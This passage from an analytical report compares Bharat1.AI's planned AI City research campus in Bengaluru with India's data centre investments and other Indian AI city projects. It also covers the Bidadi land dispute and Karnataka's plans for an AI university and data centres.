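| Buildings full of GPUs, at the price implied by Neysa's plans | About $48 million | 14 MW |

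The last row uses the earlier estimates of $60,000 per GPU, including surrounding equipment, and 800 GPUs per megawatt. The resulting cost is probably an overestimate, but it shows why it is hard to infer capacity from a pledge in dollars. At the rates in the table, $200 billion could pay for from about 4 GW of buildings full of GPUs to about 26 GW of buildings without them.

If Bharat1.AI spent its entire budget on a data centre without chips, which it has no plan to do, it could build about 80 MW, half the size of the one Reliance is building for Meta. The AI City would use roughly 8 to 9 MW, most of it for ordinary offices. If a third of the money left after construction and land went on GPUs, about $50 million would count as data centre equipment, or 0.025% of the $200 billion target.

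### Why a research campus is a different kind of asset

A data centre earns money by keeping its machines busy. It needs cheap power, good network connections and enough demand for its computing. Its customers can be anywhere, so Google could serve a bank in Singapore from Visakhapatnam without either company sending anyone there. A research campus needs people to come to it, because its main products are ideas, trained staff, new companies and, in the AI City's case, data about how people and machines behave.

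The AI City's budget comes to $26,000 for each of its 25,000 planned occupants. HyperVault expects its Hyderabad campus to create "several thousand" direct and indirect jobs. If that means 5,000, the investment would be about $1.6 million per job, 60 times as much. Neither figure measures how useful the work would be, and most of the AI City's occupants would bring existing jobs from elsewhere. But the comparison shows why a small share of India's data centre investment could still fund a large research project.

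The AI City's budget is substantial compared with research spending. At Rs 5,850 crore, it would be more than half the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which the Press Information Bureau puts at more than Rs 10,300 crore. The Morung Express reported that the American venture capital firm General Catalyst promised to invest $5 billion in India over five years, and the AI City's budget would be 13% of that.

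The two kinds of investment also lose value differently. The chips in a data centre can be out of date within about five years, and the owner has to replace them to keep charging high prices. An office building lasts for decades. A well-organised record of robots and people in the same streets might become more valuable as it grows, or worthless if simulation improves enough to replace it. That uncertainty makes $400 million of bank debt a poor way to fund the project, and is a good reason for public or philanthropic money to pay for some of the work.

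Whether the AI City should count towards the $200 billion depends on which version of the figure is used:

- If it covers the whole AI ecosystem, a research campus belongs in it. But that version had a two-year limit, and even the fastest building programme would not finish the first large building by February 2028. Only part of the budget could count.
- If it covers data centres, only the computer rooms and their equipment should count. GPUs that tenants rent from Neysa or Amazon would already be part of those companies' investments.
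- If it is a total of commitments, nothing should count yet, because no named investor or lender has committed a stated sum to the AI City. The money already spent on the Superpark could count if the company published the amount.

There is no sign that ministers included Bharat1.AI in any of these totals. Leaving it out seems right for now, because counting a campus as data centre investment would overstate India's computing capacity and hide what the campus is meant to produce.

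The project could still help India get more from its data centres. A GPU in Visakhapatnam is more valuable to the country if Indian companies have good uses for it, and the government official who complained in October of low GPU uptake described a shortage of such uses. If the Superpark helps startups become large users of computing, its effect would show up in their spending on GPUs rather than in its own power capacity.

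### Other Indian AI cities

At least five other places in India have plans for an AI city, and several have been promoted as the country's first. The table compares them with Bharat1.AI's project.

| Place | Sponsor | Announced | Purpose and size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidadi, near Bengaluru | Karnataka government | 2025, as an AI city | Township with homes and AI companies, about 9,000 acres | Farmers dispute the land acquisition |
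| Navi Mumbai | Tata, with the Maharashtra government | January 2026 | District for AI companies, 300 acres, $11 billion | Planned |
| Lucknow | Uttar Pradesh government | 2024 | Offices, startups and an AI research centre | Planned |
| Kochi | Kerala government, through Infopark | 2025 | Extension of an existing technology park | Planned |
| Hyderabad | Telangana government | 2024 | District for AI companies and research, about 200 acres | Planned |
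| AI City, Bengaluru | Bharat1.AI | February 2026 | Test district for agents and robots, 70 acres, $650 million | No site published |

Bharat1.AI's project is the most recently announced of the six and the smallest of the four whose area is listed. Bidadi would cover about 129 times as much land, though that includes homes, roads and parks. Navi Mumbai's $11 billion comes to $37 million per acre, four times the AI City's budget per acre, which suggests that the Navi Mumbai project includes much denser buildings, a lot of computing equipment or both.

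Bharat1.AI has a better claim to be first because of how soon it had startups at work. It had more than 25 by April 2026, two months after its announcement, and a government that has to acquire thousands of acres could hardly have moved as fast. But those startups are in an older technology park, and many Indian cities had buildings full of AI startups, such as ARTPARK, before 2026. If moving startups into an existing building is enough to make an AI city, Bharat1.AI was not the first.

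The plan's most distinctive part is its promise to test thousands of robots and agents among 25,000 people. None of the five other plans appears to be built around such a test. Bharat1.AI could therefore become the first in India to run such a district, but it can't claim this until the tests begin. Toyota's Woven City is already open, so the claim to be the world's first holds only if the word "humanity" sets Bharat1.AI's project apart.

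Reported funding figures for these projects may be unreliable. In 2025 the press reported that Lucknow would receive Rs 10,732 crore for its AI city. That is very close to the budget of the entire IndiaAI Mission, which suggests that someone confused the two. Both this figure and the $650 million for Humanity AI City spread without a document to support them.

### The land dispute at Bidadi

A larger site can be a disadvantage, as at Bidadi, about 30 km south-west of Bengaluru. The state government first proposed a township there in the 2000s. D. K. Shivakumar, now Karnataka's chief minister, revived the plan as deputy chief minister and promoted it as an AI city.

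Many farmers in the affected villages refuse to give up their land. They argue that it is fertile, that farming and dairy work support their families, and that money would not replace a livelihood. They want the government to withdraw the acquisition notice. Opposition politicians have taken up their cause.

The government replies that an earlier administration chose the area for development, and that a planned township would relieve pressure on Bengaluru and create jobs close to the villages. It has offered landowners either cash or a share of the developed land. Supporters argue that the land share lets farmers benefit as prices rise. But a plot in a future township can't replace this year's harvest, and its value depends on the government completing the township.

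Bharat1.AI cannot force anyone to sell. If it assembles 70 acres through private purchases, it should avoid this kind of dispute, but a single owner in the middle of the site could demand a very high price. The company could avoid that problem by buying one large plot from another developer or by becoming a tenant on government land at Bidadi or elsewhere. It has not announced plans to do either.

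### Karnataka's plans for data centres and an AI university

Karnataka has its own AI plans, which so far do not appear to include Bharat1.AI. In July 2026 Shivakumar announced an AI university in Bengaluru, which Hindustan Times' *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (2026) described as India's first with government sponsorship. Ten days later he said industry would take part and the state also wanted to teach AI to rural students, according to ANI's *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push* (2026).

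A public university could train staff for the Superpark and give the Superpark's researchers a local partner, which would be useful because most of the company's named university partners are in northern India. It could also compete with the Superpark for lecturers, company sponsors and research grants. The university appears to have no published opening date. If its first students started a four-year degree in 2027, they would graduate in 2031, two years after the AI City testbed is due.

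Shivakumar also hinted that Google might be involved in the green data centres that the state is considering near Bengaluru and on the coast, according to Rao. The coast has advantages over Bengaluru for large sites because undersea cables land there and operators can cool their machines with desalinated seawater, as Reliance plans to do in Jamnagar. The coastal cities of Mumbai and Chennai together have more than 70% of India's data centre capacity, according to Outlook Business.

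Bengaluru's strength is its workforce. Karnataka expected its software exports to exceed Rs 5.5 lakh crore (about $61 billion) in 2026, ANI reported. A campus for researchers suits the city better than a gigawatt of servers would, but the campus and servers could work together. GPUs in a green data centre near the city could meet Bharat1.AI's promise of sub-millisecond latency.

Shivakumar also wants to expand technology infrastructure beyond Bengaluru. That could leave less public money for roads and water near Sarjapur, where the AI City would need both. But a government looking for private partners might welcome a company that already has a building and some startups. Karnataka is not known to have given Bharat1.AI land, a grant or a place for the project in the state's AI policy, any of which would be the clearest sign of support.
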